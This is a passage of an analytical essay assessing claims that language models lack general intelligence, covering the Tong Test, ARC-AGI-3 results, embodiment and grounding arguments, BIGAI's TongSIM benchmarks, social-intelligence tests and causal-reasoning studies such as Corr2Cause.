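Ma and colleagues also make a better argument, which compares tasks to school exams. Teachers use marks to judge how well a student learns, but the marks are not the ability itself. Likewise, on this view, completing a list of tasks is evidence of general intelligence but not what it consists of. Evidence from a finite test can still be strong, especially if the questions are new to the candidate, and it is the only kind anyone has about human beings. Read this way, the argument is a reason to test language models on unfamiliar tasks, but no special reason to doubt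 them.

### How the Tong Test produces a score

Peng and colleagues propose the Tong Test, named after the character 通 in the Chinese term for general intelligence, as an alternative to fixed lists of tasks. The agent enters a simulated three-dimensional world containing objects, other agents and, in some scenes, human participants. They define a task as a pair

T = (φ_initial, φ_target),

where φ_initial is the set of states of the world that count as the start and φ_target is the set that count as success. Each set contains all the states s that share certain features, φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i}. For example, the cup is empty at the start and full at the end. The software represents a scene as a graph of objects and the relations between them, with variables that change over time, such as how full the cup is. It can generate new tasks without end by sampling different objects, states and actions.

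These variables are continuous, so a robot that could only pour water could perform infinitely many tasks, one for each level of water in the cup. The test measures breadth through its grades instead. It has six dimensions, five of them abilities: vision, natural language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each ability has five levels, which the designers based on infant development, expert judgment and a review of how AI has progressed. The sixth dimension is value, whose five levels range from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. The designers based these on psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

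To score an agent, testers work out which level of each ability a task requires. Cleaning a table might need vision at level 2, motor skill at level 3, cognition and reasoning at level 3, and value at level 2. The agent's level in each dimension is the highest level of task it can complete, which gives six scores, one per dimension. A failure on a combined task does not show which ability was missing, so testers would also need tasks that isolate each one.

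Because nobody can run infinitely many tasks, the Tong Test proposes testing a finite number that represent different combinations of its thirty levels. The tester then infers from the results what else the agent can do. That inference may well be sound, but people make the same kind of inference when they judge a language model by its results on many different tests.

Testing values requires a different method, because a tester who states a goal has already supplied it. The agent receives no instructions and enters a scene, such as a room where a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. If it moves the cup, the testers take this as a sign that it values safety. But it might have moved the cup because it likes tidiness, or because its training included many similar scenes. Generating new scenes for every test, as the designers require, makes the training explanation less likely.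 Testers could check for tidiness by including a cup that is out of place but in no danger.

The platform can also supply missing abilities from a library of models, so a language model could in principle take the test using other models for vision and movement. Part of its score would then reflect those models' abilities. ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk Zhu gave at a machine-learning conference in 2025, includes his claim that the test puts Tongtong at the level of a three- to four-year-old child, but it gives no score for any language model.

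A full test would need a very rich simulated world. *TongSIM* (2025), which introduces a platform for training and evaluating embodied agents, reports that a single environment supporting everything from navigation to social simulation is still largely unavailable. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, calls standardised tests useful tools to play with, not definitive measuring devices. He says general intelligence lacks the kind of precise definition that lets instruments measure temperature or pressure.

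### A small child and an obedient adult

A three-year-old sets her own goals all day and often pursues them even when others object, so she clearly has values and generates tasks. It is less clear that she can perform unlimited tasks, since she cannot read, cook a meal or book a train, and a current language model would outscore her on almost any written exam. She counts as generally intelligent only if "unlimited" refers to what she can learn to do.

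He and colleagues effectively adopt that reading when they define general intelligence as a learning process. But if potential counts, people who expect more from language models can point to what the models could do after more training. Zhu can answer that the child learns from her own activity and keeps what she learns, whereas a released model's parameters usually stay fixed until its maker trains it again. This is a real difference, although developers could reduce it by retraining more often.

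An adult might do excellent work of every kind, from repairing engines to drafting contracts, but never start anything without an order. She would not meet Zhu's definition because she does not generate her own tasks, yet most people would call her broadly intelligent.

Zhu could reply that nobody only follows orders. Someone who does so at work still eats when she is hungry and comforts a crying child, and she probably obeys because she values her job or her duty. Following an order also takes initiative, because a person told to clean the house has to discover for herself that the sink is blocked. This is true of real people, but we can still imagine someone losing her initiative, which is a kind of agency, and keeping her intelligence. Peng and colleagues describe a household robot that meets a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor and a small child who asks for sharp scissors.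 The examples show why people would want such a robot to have initiative and good values, but a robot without them might still be intelligent.

The example of the obedient adult also makes it harder to separate orders from values. If someone gives her one standing order, to look after the household, she will move a cup away from the edge of the table without being told to do that. Peng and colleagues allow designers to write values into an agent, such as a high value on human safety. They would need to explain why a value is the agent's own when an engineer writes it as a mathematical function but not when a user writes it as a standing instruction.

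### Tasks invented by people and by GPT-4o

One possible explanation is that a value described in words does not guide an agent the way a value it holds does. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this at BIGAI in *Mind the Gap*. They recruited 180 people online and excluded four who gave meaningless answers. The others filled in questionnaires about personal values and thinking style, then imagined being in a room with the everyday objects on a list and invented at least three tasks to pass the time. Some lists had 32 objects, and others had 25, leaving out entertaining ones such as dice and a basketball. Some lists also included a person, and others a mannequin.

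The researchers gave the same assignment to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It received only the assignment in one version, and in the other it also received one participant's questionnaire results, so that each participant had a simulated counterpart. Seventy-five other people then rated the tasks without knowing who or what had written them.

People who were more open to change invented tasks that the raters found more novel and more fun. A measure of self-interest predicted neither. GPT-4o invented different kinds of task from people, even when it had their profiles:

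| | People | GPT-4o, no profile | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest and household tasks | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music tasks | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Tasks for several people, when someone else was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

With the profiles, 74 per cent of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic. The raters judged its tasks less physically demanding than people's, but more novel and more fun.

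Lu and colleagues conclude that describing values in a prompt cannot replace a value system that regulates the choice of goals. Their results show that the profiles made little difference to the kinds of task GPT-4o proposed. However, they tested the link between openness and novelty only on people's tasks. They compared the model's tasks as a group with people's, by theme, share of social activities and average ratings, so their results don't show whether a more open profile led GPT-4o to propose more novel tasks.

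The experiment also provides little evidence about self-set goals, because both the participants and GPT-4o invented tasks only when the researchers asked them to. The difference in the content of their tasks measures how closely the model resembles people. A generally intelligent agent need not favor the same activities as people, such as pillow fights, which were among the participants' suggestions.

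Lu and colleagues also suggest that training on human ratings discourages models from proposing routine activities such as resting or cleaning. If this explains the pattern, a developer could change it by rewarding different answers, without giving the model a body. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and used only text. They chose GPT-4o because it was state of the art when they registered the study, but by late 2026 it was several generations old.

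### A system that masters unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games without instructions, tests whether a system can handle tasks it has not seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, defines general intelligence in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition does not mention values or a body.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click any cell. The player must work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic notions such as objects, shapes, gravity and other agents with purposes. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

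Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on first contact. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each game, not that everyone could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

S = (h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions taken by a fairly typical successful human player and a is the number the AI system takes. A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1 per cent. A system that beats the human baseline gets only a small bonus. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the first. The final score is the average over all the games.

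When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Completing only the first level of a five-level game at human efficiency earns 6.7 per cent for that game, so this score is equivalent to completing about four first levels across the 55 games. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September on the foundation's Standard harness.

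A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect from retaining reasoning and compressing history with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. This is the better comparison between models, but the Provider Adapter result may be the fairer comparison with people,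 who don't lose their train of thought between moves.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game, in effect writing down a model of the game's world. Like Zhu's crow, Astra learned each game from a small number of observations, though only after an enormous amount of training. It also used far more resources than the crow. Its run on the Standard harness cost about 26,000 dollars, or roughly 475 dollars a game, while ARC Prize estimates that it paid human testers about 13 dollars for each game they attempted.

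These results are strong evidence against the idea that systems built from language models can handle only tasks like those in their training data. The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this practice. To guard against it, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones and excludes systems it knows have had special preparation, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

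The games are only a partial test of Zhu's definition, because the foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model must work out what winning involves, but it does not decide whether to play. ARC Prize itself does not call Astra generally intelligent, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, whereas the real world is far more open-ended. Zhu could accept the scores and still say that Astra has no goals of its own.

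### Whether the definition settles the question in advance

Critics of Zhu can object that he can always give this answer. If general intelligence requires self-set goals, a model that waits for requests lacks it, however much its answers improve. His conclusion would then follow from his definition of general intelligence, regardless of what language models can do.

The usual reply is that every definition excludes something. Today's models meet Huang's definition, a wide variety of tasks, as easily as they fail Zhu's. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition excludes a system that can learn any skill but needs a thousand times as much practice as a person. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, who classify definitions of general intelligence, find that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions, and that people often present such choices as purely technical. Zhu's definition also reflects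 a choice, since it gives great weight to what a helpful member of a household would do. But according to ICLR, he has advocated the value-driven approach since 2010, so he did not invent it to exclude ChatGPT.

The reply shows that Zhu is entitled to his definition, but it supports no prediction about language models. A system that does not meet the definition could still do most office work, conduct research or cause great harm. The checklist argument makes this easy to overlook, because a sceptic can respond to every new success by saying that one more task does not make a system general.

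A developer might also easily meet the requirement that a system set its own goals. A program could prompt a model every few minutes to look at a room and decide what needs doing, and the model would then generate its own tasks. Zhu might object that the values behind those tasks came from the developer, but Peng and colleagues allow designers to build in values.

Zhu's claim is more useful as the prediction he made in July 2026, that systems without goals and values of their own will not cope reliably in open environments. The household scenes in the Tong Test could be used to check it. Testers could tell a language-model agent only to look after the home, and see whether it responds to the crying baby, the scissors and the cup. If it handled new scenes as well as a person given the same instruction, goals of its own would not be necessary for that kind of generality. If it kept overlooking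 what nobody had mentioned, even as the underlying model became more capable, his prediction would gain support. Peng and colleagues proposed the scenes but did not report how any language model performed in them.

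## Whether general intelligence needs a body and a social world

Zhu Songchun expects language models to fail in open environments partly because they have no body and do not live among people. If general intelligence means being able to do everything people do, including physical tasks such as folding laundry, it requires control of a body. Zhu's institute, BIGAI, also holds that an agent can't learn to understand the world without acting in it, and will therefore fail in new situations even if it only has to talk or write.

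### The brain in a vat

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined brains in vats in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Each brain floats in nutrients, and a supercomputer attached to its nerves gives it the normal experience of eating, working and talking to other people. Such a brain can say that it is a brain in a vat. Putnam argued that its word "vat" does not stand for real vats, because it has never had any contact with one. Ma and colleagues think a language model is in the same position. Their argument has five steps:

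1. A speaker understands a word only if the speaker can connect it with the thing it stands for. Philosophers call this connection grounding.
2. A brain in a vat cannot make the connection, however fluently it speaks.
3. A language model learns only how words follow one another in text, so it cannot make the connection either.
4. A system without grounding can only rearrange what its training text contained.
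5. Therefore a language model cannot handle situations that its training text did not cover, and it is not generally intelligent.

Putnam's thought experiment supports the first two steps but counts against the fourth. He was asking what words refer to. The brains in his vat lack grounding in that sense, but they cope with their surroundings, including new situations, as well as anyone does. If the computer presented them with an unfamiliar animal, they could learn its habits.

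BIGAI's own agent, Tongtong, makes the difficulty worse because it exists in a computer simulation. If grounding requires contact with real objects, Tongtong is a brain in a vat too. If acting in a simulated world and observing the results is enough, then a language model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again also has some grounding. Ma and colleagues must accept simulated contact, since they propose training agents in a realistic virtual world, which they call a "Tong-verse". Their disagreement with the developers of language models is therefore about how rich the feedback has to be.

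Language models also have a link to the world that Putnam's brains in vats lack, because they learn from text written by people who have handled cups and vats. Putnam supposed that everyone was in a vat and that the machinery had arisen by chance, so nobody outside could pass knowledge in. In the same book, he considered a similar link when he discussed a machine that could converse but had no senses. He thought the link too weak, because the machine would keep talking about apples in the same way if all apples disappeared. That objection applies to a model that has only its training text, but it is much weaker against one that can search the web or receive pictures from a camera.

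### Two copies of GPT-4 and a remark about the weather

Ma and colleagues support their argument with a demonstration that illustrates a worry the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese will go from one unknown symbol to the next without ever reaching a meaning.

Ma and colleagues started with the sentence "It is hot today" and let two separate sessions of GPT-4 reply to each other. One recommended water and sunscreen, and the other thanked it and suggested ice cream. After that, the sessions mostly repeated thanks and wishes for a good day in slightly different words. The published transcript contains six turns. Ma and colleagues call the experiment preliminary but say it echoes the theory that dialogue without grounding enters an endless loop.

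One conversation can show that GPT-4 was able to get stuck in this way, but not how often this happened or why. OpenAI had trained the model to be polite and helpful, a remark about the weather offers little to discuss, and neither session had a goal or a way to end the conversation. Two polite strangers who had to keep typing might also run out of things to say.

An experimenter would need many conversations with different openings to blame the lack of grounding. It would also help to compare them with conversations between people under the same rules, between models that can see, and between two sessions given a practical problem to solve together. Later language-model agents can work through hundreds of steps when a tool returns new information at each one, which suggests that the GPT-4 sessions had nothing new to react to. A supporter of grounding could welcome that explanation because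 it means that input from outside the conversation matters, but the input need not come through a body.

### The unity of knowing and acting

Ma and colleagues take their alternative from Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Ming dynasty philosopher and general who taught that people who seem to know something but do not act on it do not yet know it. This doctrine, the unity of knowing and acting (知行合一), was mainly about morality. In Wang's view, a son who can explain his duties to his parents but does not carry them out does not know them. Wang also gave bodily examples, such as that nobody knows hunger without having been hungry.

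Ma and colleagues turn the doctrine into two claims about learning. The first is that learners acquire concepts through physical experience. A baby learning what a cup is must distinguish it from a bowl or a small dustbin, and shape is not enough, since some teacups have no handle. She learns that people drink from cups by holding one, feeling its weight and the warmth of the liquid, and quenching her thirst. The second claim is that learners gain knowledge by trying things and failing. A learner may find out which of several explanations is right with a single well-chosen intervention, when she might never have found out by watching.

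Wang's doctrine is about what counts as knowledge, so it cannot show what a machine will be able to do. A doctor who has never had malaria may not know what it feels like, but she can diagnose it, treat it and recognise an unusual case. Ma and colleagues need evidence about how language models behave to show that the models will fail in new situations.

Critics who argue that general intelligence needs a body had some evidence in 2023, when language models did no better than chance at working out cause and effect in an unfamiliar toy machine by experiment, even when they received the results of their own actions. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could learn the rules of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by pressing keys and watching what changed. This supports the view that acting helps when a situation is new. However, Astra acted only by choosing keys and cells on a small grid, so its success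 shows that at least some learning by trial and error does not need a physical body. The games deliberately leave out most of what a baby learns from handling a cup, such as its weight and warmth.

### What text contains about tables and hunger

Yuan Yulin (袁毓林), a linguist at the University of Macau and Peking University, rejects the claim that text cannot supply knowledge of the world. 袁 (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, uses Plato's allegory of the cave to explain what ChatGPT and similar models got right. Prisoners who have always faced a blank wall see only the shadows of objects passing behind them, and they take the shadows for the real world. Yuan compares text to the shadows. People write about the world they live in, and a model that learns from enough of their writing can piece together an approximate picture of that world. Plato's prisoners also honour whoever best predicts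 which shadow will come next, which is close to how developers train a language model.

To show how much information text contains, Yuan searched a large collection of Chinese writing for the word "table" (桌子) and picked 33 sentences from the first 500 results. Together they mention wood, stone, iron, legs, drawers, and round and square tops. People eat, write and play mahjong at tables, and hide under them from robbers. One character gets a large bump from hitting her head on a table, and a vase falls and breaks when somebody knocks the table it is on. Yuan argues that if 33 sentences reveal this much, many thousands should come close to revealing everything people know about tables.

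Hunger is a harder case because it is a feeling. Yuan broadly agrees with Li Fei-Fei, a computer scientist known for her work on machine vision, that a language model has no body and cannot be hungry. He thinks the model can still learn that hunger comes from an empty stomach, makes people tremble, goes away after a meal and can kill. He compares such a model to a person born blind who learns from others that grass is green and the rising sun is red.

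Yuan's sentences show that the information is in the text, but not that a program starting with no knowledge can extract it. Yuan already knew what tables were when he read the sentences. In one of his examples, the Chinese phrase 坐在桌子上 literally means "sit on the table" but often describes people sitting at one. He says readers choose the right meaning because they know how people use tables. A model might learn the same distinction from other sentences about stools and meals, but only its behaviour can show whether it has.

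The behavioural evidence that 袁 cites is mixed. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 had to predict how actions in everyday tasks, such as boiling water, would change a virtual world described in text. It was right only about 60 per cent of the time. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, agreed with the conclusion that they cannot serve as simulators of the world. Others replied that 60 per cent accuracy without special training meant that the model had at least a partial picture of the world.

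Mathematics gives clearer evidence, because Ma and colleagues had used it to argue that GPT-4 had merely crammed and had not learned to reason. On questions from China's college entrance examination, GPT-4 scored 93.8 in English, where the average person scored 69, but 11 on fill-in-the-blank mathematics, where the average was 73. A year later, Yuan reports, OpenAI's o1 model answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through problems step by step and had not given it a body, so GPT-4's weakness in mathematics, though real, did not come from lacking a body.

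Yuan admits that the world a model rebuilds from text is approximate and sometimes distorted. He also says that much human knowledge is not in words, which makes training on video especially important. He therefore agrees with Ma and colleagues that text leaves something out, but unlike them, he does not think this gap prevents language models from leading to general intelligence.

### Pictures, video and robot arms

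The claim that large language models learn only from words does not apply to Emu3, which learned from images and video as well as text. Such multimodal training fills part of the gap between words and the things they refer to. A photograph of a cup records light that bounced off a real cup, so a model that learns which pictures go with the word "cup" can connect the word to the thing without relying on anyone's description.

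Ma and colleagues anticipated this reply, writing that learning from fixed images and text without interaction is still far from enough to understand a new concept. A person watching a video of a falling cup cannot catch it to see what happens. Emu3's skill with pictures does not show whether it could use a cup. If Huang Tiejun is right that Emu3's successor began to predict physical movement as its makers enlarged it, watching teaches more than Ma and colleagues allowed. An independent test with unfamiliar objects would be stronger evidence than his claim.

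Robots let a model act. Li wants to teach computers to act in three dimensions, for example by having a language model direct a robot arm to open a door or make a sandwich in response to a spoken instruction. If the arm misses the handle, a camera can show the model that the door is still shut, and the model can try again. Engineers often have the language model plan the steps and a separate program control the movements, an arrangement that *TongSIM* compares to a brain and a cerebellum.

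Such a robot would partly support both sides. It has a body, as Zhu requires, but its planner is still a language model, which fits the view of scientists such as Zhang Yaqin, who want to keep these models as one component. Using a body is also different from learning through one. If the model's parameters stay fixed while it steers the arm, anything it discovers about doors lasts only as long as the record of that session. Its understanding of doors would still come from its original training, so its success would count against the claim that an agent must learn through a body.

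### Where BIGAI's agents failed

BIGAI published its own tests of agents with simulated bodies in December 2025, and Zhu was a co-author. *TongSIM* describes a platform with 115 indoor scenes, from flats and cafés to a medieval castle, and an outdoor town. Professional designers laid out the original rooms, and a program recombined them to make more scenes. The platform has five groups of tests:

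| Test | Systems that took it | Best result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing paper balls from several rooms | One agent trained by trial and error | Finished 60% of runs | Finished 100% |
| Searching for supplies after a flood | Teams of five trained agents | Average reward of 19.24 per agent | None given |
| Crossing a crowded street | Two conventional navigation programs | 43.1 out of 100 | 92.7 out of 100 |
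| Eight household tasks | 17 language models that can read images | 24.53 out of 100 | None given |
| Seating guests in a room | Ten language models | 47.8 | None given |

The systems in the first three tests were not language models, so their failures are not evidence about language models. The failures do show that having a body and practising with it are not enough. The cleaning agent got stuck among obstacles and had trouble moving from one room to another. It could sense only an area about two metres across, which may explain why it planned long routes badly.

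In the flood test, it took two agents to collect supplies. Agents that shared information during training scored 19.24, compared with 14.75 for agents that trained independently and −6.51 for agents that moved at random.

In the street test, a simulated four-legged robot had to travel at least 40 metres through a space with 30 people walking at random. Two navigation programs succeeded in 10 and 60 per cent of attempts, while people steering by keyboard always succeeded. *TongSIM* attributes the gap to the programs' lack of social understanding. But the people steering may also have been better at seeing, steering and predicting movement, and the experiment didn't separate these skills from social understanding.

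At each step of the household tests, a language model received pictures of the room and a list of objects with their names, colours and positions. It wrote out its reasoning and a series of commands, such as to walk to an object or pick it up, and the software carried them out. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 24.53. GPT-5 scored 69.06 at choosing gifts for people, but every model did badly at spatial tasks. None scored above 12.5 at building with blocks or above 8 at jigsaw puzzles. The models did worst at working out what a set of buttons did, with a top score of 5 and nine of the 17 models scoring zero.

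Ma and colleagues would predict these low scores from models that learned about space mostly from descriptions and pictures. The scores also fit Yuan's account, since people seldom write down exactly how they turn a jigsaw piece. Oddly, though, Llama 3.2, the weakest model overall, scored 4.60 on the jigsaw task, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.05, and the older GPT-4o beat GPT-5. The task may require a skill that did not improve as the models did. Or the score may mostly reflect what a model would get by placing pieces almost at random, or the commands may have been too clumsy for the task.

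*TongSIM* also gives no score for a child, an adult or Tongtong on the household tasks, so readers can't tell whether 24.53 is far below a small child's level or whether BIGAI's alternative does better. The researchers did no extra training, so each model had to control an unfamiliar body by following written instructions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A better experiment would train one copy of a language model in these simulated homes and give another copy the same amount of extra training on text and video. Both would then attempt new household tasks and new problems that don't involve a body, such as planning an event by email. If practice with a body helped only with housework, it would be a way to acquire physical skills. If it also helped with the other problems, Zhu would have good evidence that general intelligence depends on learning through a body.

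### Whether current models score nothing on social intelligence

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Zhu made social intelligence central to his case. According to 晓静, he uses the term to mean understanding responsibilities, rights and interests, guessing intentions, reading between the lines and taking part in complex cooperation. She reports that he considers it the last barrier before AGI and thinks every current large model fails at it completely. She is paraphrasing him, and she names no test or score.

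The seating test from Zhu's own institute contradicts the claim if he meant it literally. The agent has to seat a group of guests, chosen from 59 characters with their own backgrounds, relationships and quarrels. It interviews the guests about their wishes, explores the room and proposes a plan, which a program scores by how well it satisfies them. The researchers prepared 7,000 such problems and gave each wish or quarrel a weight. They also measured whether the agent put strong wishes first:

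PG = S_high − S_low,

where S_high is the share of strong wishes that the plan satisfied and S_low is the share of weak ones. The figure was positive for all ten models and highest for GPT-5, at 15.4 points. The models scored between 34.7 and 56.9 on social preferences, and four of them scored above 85 on handling conflicts between guests.

Every model did worse on preferences that involved the physical setting, by about 16 to 28 points. This is the opposite of what one would expect if social skill were the last barrier. One explanation is that people write constantly about what they want from one another, so text may record social life better than physical surroundings. The test may also have made the social part easy. Language models played the guests, and if a guest states a preference when asked, the tested model has little to infer. *TongSIM* reports no human score, so the results cannot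 show how far the models are from people.

Another measure of social ability is whether a system can work out what someone else believes, even when the belief is false. Suppose Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves, and Michal moves it to box B. Natalie should look in box A when she comes back. ChatGPT answered correctly in an example that Ma and colleagues reproduce from 2023 research. In another version Natalie never leaves the room, but ChatGPT still answered that she would look in box A, on the grounds that she had not seen Michal move the ring. It had apparently matched the story to the usual puzzle and given the usual answer. Researchers disagreed that year about whether such models understood beliefs. The failure was a reason to doubt the models of 2023 but is not evidence about those of 2026.

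The seating test and the ring puzzle do not cover much of Zhu's list, including complex cooperation and an understanding of who is responsible for what. To test those, researchers could put a language model in a team of people for several weeks and change the team's duties without telling the model directly. They could check whether it noticed who now had authority, which promises still held and who had been offended, and compare its performance with a human newcomer's.

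## Whether language models can reason about causes

Zhu Songchun argues that language models will fail in unfamiliar situations partly because they have a poor grasp of causes. A system that knows only which things tend to occur together can predict well until someone intervenes. Its predictions may then go wrong, and an agent intervenes whenever it acts. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, where Zhu used to teach, gave the most precise version of this criticism in 2018. Chinese philosophers were still debating in 2025 how much of it held up after GPT-4.

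### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Wu Xiaoan and Yu Qinyuan, of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, explain them with everyday examples in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* (2025). At the lowest level, seeing, someone who hears a cock crow can expect the sun to rise soon, although the cock does not cause the sunrise. The next level, doing, covers questions about the effect of an action, such as what would happen to a café's sales if it doubled its prices tomorrow. The highest, imagining, covers questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Pearl holds that information sufficient for one level is not enough for the level above.

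For example, a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Patients | Took the drug | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

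Patients who took the drug recovered less often, so a randomly chosen patient whose chart lists the drug can be expected to do worse. That prediction is correct as an inference from observation, but the drug raised the recovery rate by ten percentage points among both the very ill and the less ill. It looks harmful only because most of the people who took it were very ill to begin with.

To work out what would happen if every patient took the drug, one has to weight the two groups by their share of all patients, not by their share of those who happened to receive it. Pearl writes do(drug) for an action imposed from outside:

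P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The same calculation for withholding the drug from everyone gives 60 per cent. This assumes that severity is the only thing that affects both the doctors' choice and the patient's recovery.

The table does not justify that assumption. Every number in it could be the same if the doctors had assigned the drug by lottery and recorded severity a week later, and the drug itself had made people severely ill. In that case, 58 per cent would recover if everyone took the drug, against 72 per cent if nobody did. Data from more patients would not show which explanation is right, because the two differ in what causes what.

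Imagining needs still more information. A severely ill patient took the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. A perfect trial on severe patients would show 50 per cent recovering with the drug and 40 per cent without. Perhaps 40 in every 100 recover either way and the drug cures ten more, in which case there is an 80 per cent chance that she would have recovered anyway. Or perhaps the drug cures 50 who would have stayed ill and prevents the recovery of the 40 who would have got better without it, in which case she would not have recovered without the drug. Both possibilities fit the trial exactly, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how the drug works.

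Pearl called machine learning curve fitting and argued that, because it finds patterns in data, it is limited to seeing. He also compared deep-learning systems to the prisoners in Plato's cave, an image that Yuan Yulin uses to defend ChatGPT. Pearl's remedy was a causal inference engine, a program that stores a diagram of what influences what and combines it with data to calculate answers.

### The evidence of 2023

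In 2023, Ma, Zhang and Zhu argued that language models lacked general intelligence, relying on two experiments that removed familiar words from reasoning problems. Both experiments are now out of date because they tested GPT-4 and older models.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test meant to separate causal reasoning from knowledge. A model can repeat that hot stoves burn people because thousands of texts mention it, so the researchers replaced real things with letters and had a program generate the questions.

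Each question describes a closed system of two to six variables, lists which of them correlate and which are independent, and makes a causal claim. The model must judge whether the claim follows, meaning that it is true in every causal diagram that fits the description. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, the only diagram that fits has A and B both causing C, so "A directly causes C" is valid. If instead A correlates with B and B with C, but A and C are independent for any given value of B, three diagrams fit. A could cause B, which causes C; C could cause B, which causes A; or B could cause both A and C. "A directly causes B" is invalid because it is true in only the first of these. The program applied this rule to 6,325 diagrams and produced more than 200,000 questions.

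Only about 15 per cent of the claims in the test set were valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of claims the model called valid that really were) with recall R (the share of valid claims that it found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4 scored 29.1, against 20.4 for uniform random guessing. Even this small lead overstates GPT-4's ability, because GPT-3 Curie, an older model, scored 26.4 by calling every claim valid. The published guessing score is also a little low, since a fair coin would average about 23. The best of the 17 models, with 33.4, was BART MNLI, a much smaller system trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

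Jin and colleagues then trained models on the questions. The best model scored 94.7, but its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z. Changing the letters would not have affected a system that had learned to work out causes. This was the most damaging result for language models, because it showed that a high score could come from the style of the questions.

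Corr2Cause is a limited test of causal reasoning. It assumes there are no hidden causes, which are the main difficulty in real cases like the hospital's. Its questions don't cover how large an effect is or what would have happened otherwise. A well-known procedure solves every question mechanically. Most people who had never studied that procedure would probably do badly too, but the published results include no human score.

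Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, studied logic, not causes. Zhu was a co-author. The first author, Xiaojuan Tang, is not the Tang Jie who founded Zhipu. Her team used ten artificial family trees, each with 26 people and about 35 basic facts, such as who is whose parent. In one version the relations had their ordinary names. In the other they were called r1, r2 and so on, so that a model could use only the facts and rules in front of it. With an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored as follows:

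| Task | Words | Symbols | Guessing | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction: judge whether a new fact is true | 86.2% | 71.1% | 50.1% | 100% |
| Induction: state the rule behind a set of facts | 53.9% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 57.1% |
| Abduction: pick the facts and rule that explain an observation | 33.4% | 31.2% | not given | 100% |

The fall in induction is large, but its exact size is uncertain because a second table in the same paper gives 53.6 per cent with words and 21.4 per cent with symbols for what appears to be the same task. Even a logic program built for the task found only 57.1 per cent of the expected rules, so GPT-4's score with words was already close to the practical maximum.

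GPT-4 had already learned how aunts and cousins are related and so had little to infer, which better explains the gap. When the researchers removed the facts and left only the familiar words, it still produced 35.7 per cent of the rules, more than it did with all the facts written in symbols.

Ma and colleagues wrote that performance dropped almost to chance once symbols replaced words. On deduction, ChatGPT did drop that far, scoring between 53 and 56 per cent, but GPT-4 scored about 70. They illustrated the claim with a different set of puzzles, about cows and squirrels, in which the words gave no useful hints. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT scored about 69 per cent on the simplest of those puzzles, with or without the words.

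### Causal tests since 2023

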